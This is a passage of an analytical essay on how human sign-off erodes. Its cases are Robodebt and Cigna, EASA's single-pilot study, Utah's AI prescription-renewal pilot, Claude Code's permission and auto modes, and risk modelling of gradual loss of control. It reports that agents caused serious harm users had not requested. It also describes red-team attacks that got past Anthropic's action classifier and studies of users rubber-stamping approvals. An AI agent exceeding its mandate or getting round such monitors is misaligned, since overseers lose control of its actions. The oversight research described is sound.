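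Eleven years and two inquiries after the decision, the sequence of documents was far more certain than what the people involved had known or intended. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reviewed much of the same material as the Royal Commission and held private hearings on 35 days. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers while they prepared the submission to Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It judged both to be serious corrupt conduct, but did not refer either person for prosecution because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal court. It cleared the other four people, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had concluded that Campbell knew the proposal would mislead Cabinet and kept silent, and that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing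 to make an obvious inquiry. The two bodies applied different tests, so their findings do not strictly contradict each other.

ProPublica had no power to compel anyone to cooperate. It relied on former employees, most of whom would not give their names, and on a spreadsheet Cigna kept to track how fast its doctors worked. Without that spreadsheet, there would have been complaints about unfair denials but no figure of 1.2 seconds. ProPublica reported that in May 2023 a committee of the House of Representatives asked Cigna for internal documents, and that several state and federal regulators were also looking into PXDX. The Court of Justice needed the least evidence because it only had to interpret the law. Its ruling required a persistent claimant and one finding about how banks used low scores.

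For years, Robodebt and PXDX would have looked like gradual change to outsiders, and the Australian government even insisted that nothing had changed. It turned out that people had devised both schemes, discussed them in meetings and approved them. The lack of a visible decision is therefore weak evidence that nobody made one, particularly inside a company that has no duty to publish. Inquiries can make the opposite mistake, since investigators asked to find out who was responsible will tend to find somebody. The surviving drafts make that unlikely for Robodebt, but it would be a real risk in a case like Schufa's, where hundreds of lenders each held a small part of the record.

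## Human approval being decided now: airline pilots, prescriptions and AI agents

The decision behind Robodebt stayed hidden for years. Regulators and companies are now making comparable decisions about airline pilots, medical prescriptions and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer). Outsiders can follow some of these decisions much more easily than others. Aircraft manufacturers want one pilot to fly alone for part of a long flight, and Europe's regulator has published its reasons for not allowing this yet. Utah signed an agreement that could end doctors' prior approval of some prescriptions, and the state's medical board says it found out only after the system had gone live. Users of AI agents have been turning off approval requests in their own settings, and in August 2026 one company changed the default.

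### One pilot awake in the cockpit

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns sleeping. Manufacturers have proposed carrying fewer extra pilots through extended minimum-crew operations, in which one of two pilots would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone with the autopilot on. A possible later step is single-pilot operations, in which one pilot would fly alone from takeoff to landing.

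The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a rulemaking task on the first proposal. Its stated aim was to write rules that would allow the practice while keeping flights at least as safe as they are with two pilots. EASA also commissioned research, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, into whether that was possible.

In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) set out how two pilots handle more than 20 situations, such as a fuel leak or a sick passenger, then worked through each one again with one pilot asleep. They drew on published studies, interviews with industry, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. They used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep. In a simulator of the long-haul A350, lone pilots faced equipment failures and a medical emergency in the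 cabin. The procedure they studied had one pilot away from the controls for 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake up, recover and take a briefing. European guidance already lets a pilot nap during a flight for up to 45 minutes.

People think poorly just after waking, and earlier studies suggest that this can last for up to 35 minutes. A lone pilot might therefore have to manage an emergency for half an hour before the other could safely help. Pilots in the experiments doubted that anyone, especially a captain, would wait that long. Some emergencies also leave no time to wait. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time.

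Two pilots also watch each other for signs of illness. In a 1971 study of simulated illness, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice that something was wrong. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could match another pilot's judgement. Pilots would probably reject sensors attached to the body, and cameras that track the eyelids may not work reliably through sunglasses. Software could check for illogical inputs, but a pilot in cruise may have no reason to make any inputs for long periods. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

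Tiredness is a more ordinary danger. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Toilet breaks are another problem, and better software cannot solve it. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for the planned shift, but healthy pilots go only a little over two hours between visits to the toilet, which is less than the shift.

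A lone pilot has nobody to check their decisions. In the A350 experiment, one pilot made an error in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. In the A320 simulator, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. This offers limited reassurance, because the fire started when the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit, and the experiment had few participants.

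In June 2025, EASA concluded that with current cockpits, equal safety between flying with one pilot at the controls and flying with two "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that flying with one is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of the systems in development to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work.

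EASA's standard was still demanding. It compared the proposed crew directly with the existing one, whereas the FAA had considered only whether two people were enough for the first two-pilot jets. EASA's researchers also came close to running the simulator comparison that ALPA, the American pilots' union, had requested in 1981 and never got.

The savings are also less certain than they were then. Rutten and colleagues assumed that regulators would not let pilots work longer hours, so they expected airlines to pay for new equipment and training and gain little. Their assumption about hours may turn out to be wrong, since the manufacturers want to put fewer pilots on long flights, and longer permitted hours would make that easier.

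Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* reported that EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change before one pilot could fly alone. It now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew's alertness and guards against security threats. Airlines would first have to use this technology with two pilots and show that it makes flying safer. That evidence could later become the manufacturers' best argument for letting one of the pilots sleep during the flight. European law specifies the number of pilots, so any such change would require an amendment, which opponents such as ALPA could publicly oppose.

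### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend particular rules for companies that want to test AI systems. One of those companies, Doctronic, runs a medical chatbot. The legal basis for its trial is the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The agreement was to last 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either party could end it at any time.

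The agreement left the law unchanged. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules, including those on unlicensed practice, when Doctronic's software renewed prescriptions within agreed limits. It also promised not to discipline Doctronic's doctors merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the software. A doctor's name could therefore appear on a prescription the doctor had not examined. Cigna's doctors similarly were reported to have signed refusals they had not read, but Utah set out its arrangement in a public document. Patients kept their right to sue. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

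Suppose a patient is running out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. She proves her identity online and uploads a photograph of the bottle. Software compares her prescription with pharmacy records from a service called Surescripts. She then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It passes complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor.

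The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including contraceptives and treatments for high cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The software is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

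The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has issued it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctors' sign-off would end at the start of Phase 2. A doctor could still find a mistake then, but perhaps only after the patient had collected the drug. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before moving on, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but doesn't specify what results it must achieve. State officials later said that the company would first have to show "consistent safety". That lets them keep the doctors' approval in place, but also leaves them to decide what counts as safe.

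### What the first months in Utah showed

Utah announced its trial of AI prescription renewals with Doctronic on 6 January 2026 (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident about three months after launch. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. There was no solid evidence yet that patients had benefited.

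Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gave results for the first five months, when a doctor still had to approve each renewal. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic, so the state began an independent review.

At those rates, the software would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. A doctor can stop all 65 in Phase 1, but in Phase 3, when doctors would check 5–10% of renewals, they would see only three to seven of them. Many of these disagreements may not matter much. Doctronic itself rated earlier disagreements on a published medical risk scale and put none above "minor-to-moderate". The software may also improve before Phase 3.

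The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued that agreement rates alone could not show that the software was safe to use without a doctor's prior approval. The arithmetic supports this, because the trial's first phase can reveal common errors but is too small to rule out rare ones. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be far too high for a drug that thousands of people take.

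### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. They said the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was available to patients. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped needing the treatment.

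State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal, said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. The reply dealt with the current risk but did little to answer the complaint about timing. The board could have commented on the later phases during the more than ten weeks between the signing of the agreement and its announcement.

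The most useful discussion of the risks was the state's own *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy issued two weeks later. It considered whether the software needed a patient's full medical record, which might contain recent test results or a doctor's note about stopping a drug. Pharmacy records do not reliably include these. The office conceded that missing information matters most in treating long-term illness, which is what the trial covers.

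But the office also doubted that ordinary refills got much scrutiny. Doctors often approve them from a queue, sometimes for a colleague's patients, with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without a doctor's authorisation. If the office is right, the trial threatens doctors' formal control over refills more than their effective control. The argument resembles the one about mortgage underwriters, whose verdicts did not predict which borrowers would fall behind. Researchers had checked the loans in that case, but the office acknowledged that national data on how carefully doctors review refills are limited.

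It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free online appointment, but let them decline both. One reason was that the list already left out the drugs for which a full record would matter most. This reason is not entirely convincing, because the memorandum itself mentions kidney tests for people taking metformin, a diabetes drug, and liver tests for people taking statins, and both are on the list. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that the original review had left on the list, and requiring extra questions, tests and appointments for patients on certain blood thinners.

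Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticised several of these drugs, so their objections had some effect. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a statement from its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms had capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees, and the office proposed exempting renewals from this cap.

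Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Utah had since added pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on. The Doctronic agreement is a permitting decision, since no doctor or patient has to use the software. If it leads to wider use, a historian will be able to name the officials who signed it, but may find it harder to date when doctors stopped approving renewals, because that depends on when the state lets each company move to its next phase.

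### How an agent asks for permission

Programmers have been making similar decisions for themselves, often several times a day. An AI agent uses tools to act on a computer, for example by editing files or sending messages. If a programmer asks Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug, it might read the program, change a file and run a test. When Anthropic introduced an alternative in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent still asked the user by default before every file change and command.

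Users can reduce these interruptions by telling the agent not to ask again about a particular kind of command, or by writing a rule that allows it. Some rules are much broader than they look. A rule that allows any command in the Python programming language permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Users can also turn off permission requests completely, in what Anthropic calls bypass mode.

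In auto mode, a separate AI system called a classifier checks each action before the agent takes it. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system can return to asking for approval each time.

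Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used these controls before auto mode became the default. Among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The share rose gradually, with no obvious point at which users stopped checking.

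The figures cover one company's product, and almost all of the work was programming. Some of the rise may reflect people changing a default setting they disliked. People who complete 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up after ten, so the figures do not prove that experience made anyone less cautious.

Later figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that many approvals had become a habit. Users approved 97% of requests, though most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written at least one rule allowing commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

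### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tried to measure carelessness more directly. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.) Anthropic then ran its classifier on the same commands. Its published totals imply the following breakdown:

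| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. As the table shows, they caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point over the classifier alone.

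This is good evidence that frequent requests for approval are a weak safeguard, but it probably understates how well people can review them. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if files disappeared. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product and had a commercial reason to reduce interruptions. The company reported that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes.

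Anthropic's evidence from real work is less clear. The company had an AI model grade the damage in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Outside testers at Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it.

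### Whether experienced users still supervise

Some writers fear that AI agents will gradually displace human oversight. A blog post, *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), describes a study called *Habituation at the Gate*, which covered more than 11,000 reviews of AI agents' code. Over time, the reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. This resembles the loss of judgement that *Policy myopia* predicts for institutions, but it could also mean that the code had improved. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic cites, argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risks grow with autonomy.

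Anthropic's researchers found that new users interrupted its AI agent, Claude Code, in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's instruction and stopping. The researchers think experienced users stop approving each step and start watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. People also looked more critically at larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve, compared with 3% of individual requests.

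The higher interruption rate is only weak evidence of careful supervision. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that even experienced users let the agent work without intervening more than 90% of the time. Users who had turned off approvals could also correct the agent only by interrupting it, whereas others could refuse its next request. The most common reason for interrupting, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were paying attention to their work, but the figures do not measure how often they noticed something dangerous.

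The same study found that, among customers who had built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. An AI model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. People may understandably stop approving every step of a job with hundreds of steps, but they are also most likely to lose track of such jobs.

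### Settings, employers and defaults

Until August 2026, manual approval in Claude Code was lost largely through users' separate choices. Each user decided about one project or one kind of command, and nobody decided that users in general should stop checking. Brokers had given high-speed traders unfiltered access in much the same way, but Anthropic could count its users' choices as they made them, while the SEC had to rely on a consultancy's estimates.

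On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. For users who had already allowed most commands, the change partly confirmed what they were already doing. It may also have given them more protection than before, because auto mode ignores their broadest rules for allowing commands, so that commands cannot skip the classifier. Users who had kept the original setting lost a check they had never chosen to give up. They could switch back with a keyboard shortcut, but many people never change default settings.

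An employer's administrator can also set one mode as the default for the whole organisation or disable auto mode. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because constant approval requests were driving its engineers to bypass the checks. A programmer at either company may therefore work without approving each command because a manager chose auto mode, and the manager could choose only among the modes that Anthropic had built.

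Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In late October it began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps too, although the published tests had covered only Claude Code. Programmers can usually run a program to see whether it works, but Anthropic had warned in a February study that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

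## Whether these histories can be modelled as chains of events

Engineers developed the event tree, the usual tool for estimating how likely people are to lose a check, for sudden events such as a burst pipe. Anthropic's switch to auto mode on 14 August 2026 is easy to mark on such a diagram because it has a date and the company could have decided otherwise. The earlier rise in sessions without manual approval is much harder to mark because many users each changed their own settings at different times. An estimate has to account for both kinds of change.

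### How an event tree works

An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions about what happens next. If a cooling pipe bursts in a nuclear reactor, for example, the questions might be whether the plant still has electric power, whether the emergency pumps start and whether the containment building holds. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome, such as a safe shutdown or a release of radiation. The method was first used on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975 (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*).

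The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, but each of these must take the earlier events into account. For three events, the rule is:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose that after a burst pipe the power fails one time in 100 and the pumps fail two times in 100. The pumps run on electricity and always fail when the power does, so both fail in one burst in 100. An analyst who treated the two failures as unrelated would estimate that both fail in one burst in 5,000, a fiftieth of the true rate.

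An event tree needs a list of events defined in advance, an order for them, and a probability for each branch given the branches before it. Nuclear engineers can work from the plant's design, and NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* guides them in identifying initiating events and setting out the sequences that follow. Someone modelling how an industry will change over thirty years has no such design to work from.

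### How analysts of AI risk treat gradual harm

Most recent work applies these methods to AI risks that have a clear beginning. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model capable of sophisticated phishing without adequate safeguards. Its tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack and whether it reaches critical infrastructure.

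In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. For example, 20 attempts a year with a 5% chance of success and $2 million of damage per success give an expected loss of $2 million a year. Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control, but do not claim that it suits diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption. Jackson and colleagues also leave labour displacement out of their study.

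Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against event trees in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, their study of how an AI company might lose control of the systems it uses internally. One reason was that an event tree needs a clear triggering event, "which may not exist" when control is lost gradually. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* assigns no probabilities to its gradual pathway. It cites the 2010 Flash Crash as a precedent, noting that the market collapsed in minutes but the move to automated trading took years. An event tree that began with the large sale of futures that afternoon would model the collapse but take the earlier move to automated trading as given.

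Wisakanto and colleagues make the most serious attempt to include slow change. They place "propagation operators" between the steps of a chain to describe how a risk grows or spreads. In one example, an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses. The small harms add up (accrual), other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias (correlation), and doctors come to rely on them (entrainment). Assessors usually judge the size of these effects from the available evidence and choose a broad band of probability instead of an exact figure. A step can also be the crossing of a critical threshold, so a slow process can enter the chain as an event.

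*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that looking for events and looking for patterns over time are "not mutually exclusive categories", since a long process may contain recognisable incidents. This fits the airliner cockpit, where crews shrank over decades but much of the change happened through rulings and contracts with specific dates.

### Five decisions about the cockpit

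An analyst estimating the probability that United Airlines will eventually fly its Boeing 737s with two pilots might reduce the history to five decisions.

| Decision | Date | Did it favour the smaller crew? |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA replaces the weight rule with a workload standard | April 1965 | Yes |
| The FAA certifies the 737 for two pilots | December 1967 | Yes |
| Arbitrators rule on United's 737s | 1970 | No |
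| The presidential Task Force reports on two-pilot jets | July 1981 | Yes |
| United's pilots ratify a contract allowing two | August 1981 | Yes |

Even the order of events has to be chosen, because it can differ between airlines. *MEMORANDUM OPINION*, Judge Gordon's ruling in a case between Piedmont and the pilots' union, records that the airline decided in 1965 to buy twelve 737s, a year before the union adopted its three-pilot policy and two years before the FAA certified the aircraft. A tree for Piedmont would need to put the purchase before both events, while a tree for an airline that bought the 737 later would not.

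The probabilities here are only illustrative. If each of the five decisions had a 0.8 chance of favouring the smaller crew, given that all the earlier ones did, the chance of all five favouring it would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. On these figures, United would probably have kept its third pilot.

The arbitrators ruled for three pilots in 1970, and that branch of the tree ends there, with three people in the cockpit. But the ruling lasted only for the next contract, and eleven years later United's pilots accepted a crew of two. The refusal only delayed the change, but the tree shows it as final.

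To correct this, suppose that each new contract reopens the question with the same 0.8 chance of a smaller crew. A refusal then has a 0.2 chance of lasting through each round, and a 0.2 cubed, or 0.008, chance of lasting through three. The table shows how much this changes the result.

| Assumption | Chance that the smaller crew wins in the end |
|---|---|
| Every decision is final | 0.33 |
| Only the arbitrators' refusal can be reopened, up to three times | 0.41 |
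| Any refusal can be reopened, up to three times | 0.99 |

A dated decision can therefore have little effect on the final outcome. If every decision is final, a 1970 ruling for two pilots leaves a 0.64 chance (0.8 squared) that the two remaining decisions go the same way, while a ruling for three leaves no chance of a smaller crew. If later contracts can reopen the same ruling up to three times, the chance of a smaller crew is about 0.64 whichever way the arbitrators rule, and their choice changes it by only half a percentage point.

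United kept its third pilot for more than a decade, so a 0.8 chance of removal per round was probably too high for most of the 1970s. A lower chance would mainly have delayed the result. If it were only 0.3, the third pilot would remain after three rounds about 34% of the time, but after ten rounds less than 3% of the time. The delay still mattered to anyone who thought three pilots safer, since United's passengers had the third pilot in the meantime.

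The calculation also assumes that a check can be removed after earlier refusals but never restored. That fits the 737, where nobody put the third pilot back, but not the stockbroker's check on clients' orders, which the SEC restored as software in 2010. Touzet and colleagues mention Markov chains as a way to model sequences in which each step depends on the last, and these chains can include restoration. If each round had a 0.8 chance of removing a check that was in place and a 0.1 chance of restoring one that was gone, the check would be missing about 89% of the time in the long run. An analyst who leaves out restoration will find that almost every check eventually disappears, because the model has no way to bring one back.

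### What the archives leave out

An analyst would use historical cases to replace invented probabilities with real ones, but archives record formal decisions better than gradual changes in practice. A regulator publishes an order when it abolishes a check, but nobody writes a document when reviewers gradually stop reading the files.

Suppose 100 human checks disappeared, 40 by decision and 60 by drift. If records survive for 90% of the decisions and 20% of the drift, a historian will find 36 decisions and 12 cases of drift. Three-quarters of the documented cases will be decisions, with a date and an author, although decisions removed only 40% of the checks. Documented cases therefore overstate how often the loss of a check can be traced to a decision.

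A modeller can correct for this by weighting the cases. If only one case of drift in five leaves a record, counting each documented case as five recovers the original 60. But nobody knows the real survival rates. If drift left a record only 10% of the time, the historian would find six cases, and weighting each by five would give only half the true number. Robodebt and Cigna's batch denials also complicate the correction, because both looked like drift from outside until investigators found the decisions behind them.

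A history of lost sign-off includes only cases in which the people who wanted to remove it eventually succeeded, so probabilities of removal estimated from it will be too high. It leaves out checks that survived. European airliners, for example, still have two pilots at the controls because EASA was not satisfied that one would be as safe. It would be better to start with the checks listed in old procedure manuals and find out what became of each. Manuals list only formal checks, however, so this method would miss habits such as a floor trader asking whether a customer had typed an extra zero.

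Jackson and colleagues report similar problems with records of AI incidents, where developers may publicise successes and omit failures, and it is often unclear how much the AI contributed. Software logs could make drift easier to measure than paper records did, as Anthropic's counts of approvals show, but the company that holds the logs decides which figures to publish.

### How finely to divide a process

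An analyst can always divide a process into more steps, which can lower the estimated probability of the outcome even though the process is the same. United's 1981 contract, for example, required negotiators to agree on terms, the union's board to waive its policy and the pilots to vote. If each of the five cockpit decisions has a 0.8 probability of favouring the smaller crew, the chance that all five do is about 0.33. If the analyst splits each decision in two and gives every half a probability of 0.8, the chance that all ten favour the smaller crew is about 0.11.

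Splitting a decision into more stages shouldn't change its overall probability. If a decision has a 0.8 chance, its two halves must have probabilities that multiply to 0.8, such as about 0.89 each. But people are reluctant to assign high probabilities to many stages in a row. *multiple stage fallacy* warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, since each new one makes the conclusion look less likely.

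Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, used the example of the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky's main point, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is that anyone judging a late stage must assume Trump has already passed the earlier ones, which would make him a much stronger candidate than he seemed at the start. The same applies to the 1981 contract. If the FAA, the arbitrators and the Task Force had all favoured two pilots, United's pilots would have had few arguments left, and 0.8 would be too low a probability for the final vote.

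Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate Yudkowsky had criticised, defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He points out that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete each step towards a purchase, multiply the shares and get fairly good predictions. The defence is sound where many people go through the same steps, because the business can count how many drop out at each one. United's pilots gave up the third seat only once, so there is nothing comparable to count.

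Jackson and colleagues report that the workshop's participants doubted more generally whether adding detail was worthwhile. When evidence is thin, a finely divided model can look more accurate than it is. An analyst can guard against this by fixing the level of detail before estimating anything, and by checking whether a coarser tree gives roughly the same answer.

Another problem is that any loss of control consists of events if it is divided into small enough steps. Every new version of Freddie Mac's software had a release date, and every programmer who turned off approval requests did so at a particular minute. If all of these count as events, the view that control was lost gradually is false by definition, and we learn nothing about whether a person chose to end human review.

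Modellers can avoid listing thousands of tiny steps by treating the crossing of a threshold as one event, as Wisakanto and colleagues allow. For mortgages, the event might be software first processing more than half of all applications. On the available figures, this probably happened between 1997 and 2002. This event is a reasonable entry on a tree, and an analyst could have estimated its probability beforehand.

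But half is an arbitrary threshold, and nine-tenths would give a different date. A threshold is more meaningful if something changes there, for instance if lenders stop training underwriters and can no longer go back to human sign-off. Finding that point would require a yearly count of trained underwriters, because a count of loans doesn't measure how many people could still do the work. Even then, the tree would have a branch at which nobody could have said no, so the threshold could date the loss of control without making anyone responsible for it.

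### What an analyst could have listed in 1964

The five cockpit decisions are easy to identify in hindsight. In 1964, after the Civil Aeronautics Board's study of jet cockpits, a careful analyst might have predicted the repeal of the weight rule, the certification of new jets and some fight over contracts, but would hardly have foreseen a presidential panel, airline deregulation or a jump in fuel prices. These three events helped determine when United's pilots conceded.

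Jackson and colleagues explain that the classical method assumes engineers can specify most failures in advance. The method works for a reactor with known components, but poorly for AI systems that people use in open-ended settings. A risk model covers only the scenarios someone thought of, so many current estimates may be lower bounds on the risk.

The usual reply is to list conditions instead of particular events. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working backwards from the harm as well as forwards from its causes. This works quite well for the 737. An airline could drop the third pilot only if both the aircraft's certificate and the airline's contract with its pilots allowed it. An analyst could have written down both conditions in 1964 without foreseeing how either would be met.

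The difficulty returns when the analyst has to assign probabilities. "The contract allows two pilots by 1981" is a clear enough event, but in 1964 its probability depended on fuel prices, competition and politics over the next seventeen years. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands for such cases to avoid false precision. A band from 10% to 90% would have reflected the uncertainty, but it would have been too wide to be much use to either side.

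Past automation could be used to test such models. Someone could give analysts only documents from before 1965, ask them to draw a tree of possible events, and compare it with what happened. Insurers check flood models against flood records in a similar way, but Jackson and colleagues stress that models of AI catastrophe have no such record. The test would be imperfect, because most analysts know that airliners now have two pilots and would find it hard to ignore that when estimating probabilities.

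### One cost pressure behind many decisions

The FAA, the arbitrators, the Task Force and United's pilots made their decisions separately, but all were under the same pressure to cut crew costs, so the outcome of one decision is some evidence about the others.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the pressure to cut costs is strong with probability 0.7 and weak with probability 0.3. Each decision has a 0.95 chance of favouring the smaller crew under strong pressure and a 0.45 chance under weak pressure. Taken alone, each decision still has a 0.8 chance of favouring the smaller crew. But the chance that all five do so rises from 0.33 to 0.55, because the decisions usually face the same pressure.

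The same dependence makes a refusal last longer. If arbitrators refuse once, there is about an 83% chance that the pressure is weak. If the pressure doesn't change, the refusal has a 14% chance of surviving three more rounds, compared with 0.8% when the rounds were independent. The refusal lasts mainly because the pressure is weak, and would not last long if the pressure grew. United's experience fits this pattern, since it dropped its third pilot only after deregulation had exposed it to cheaper rivals.

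If one flood could disable two pumps, nuclear engineers normally add a term for that common cause instead of treating the pumps as independent. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, publishes guidance on estimating how often such failures occur. Touzet and colleagues suggest similar tools for AI, including Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. For the cockpit, one box for cost pressure would have arrows to all five decisions.

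This is a good answer in principle, and it makes the analyst state an assumption that would otherwise stay hidden. But the numbers are hard to find. Engineers can draw on the records of many similar pumps, whereas the dispute over United's 737s happened once. The number of possible connections also grows quickly, since five quantities can form ten pairs and ten can form 45. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk assume independence, which is "rarely justified".

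Carlucci and colleagues describe how shared pressure could weaken several safeguards at once inside an AI company. In their account, staff adjust different controls separately, and each change is sensible on its own, but the same pressures push all the changes towards less control. They worked from public documents and did not observe this happening at any company. Kulveit and colleagues fear something similar on a larger scale. A model that treats the safeguards as independent would leave out this shared pressure.

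A common-cause term also assumes that the cause comes from outside the chain. But when brokers gave high-speed traders unfiltered market access, each broker that switched off its filter could take clients from those that had not, which increased the pressure on them to do the same. A standard Bayesian network can't contain such a loop, because its arrows must never lead back to where they started. Modellers can get round this by drawing a copy of the network for each year, with arrows from one year to the next, but this requires more probabilities that nobody has measured.

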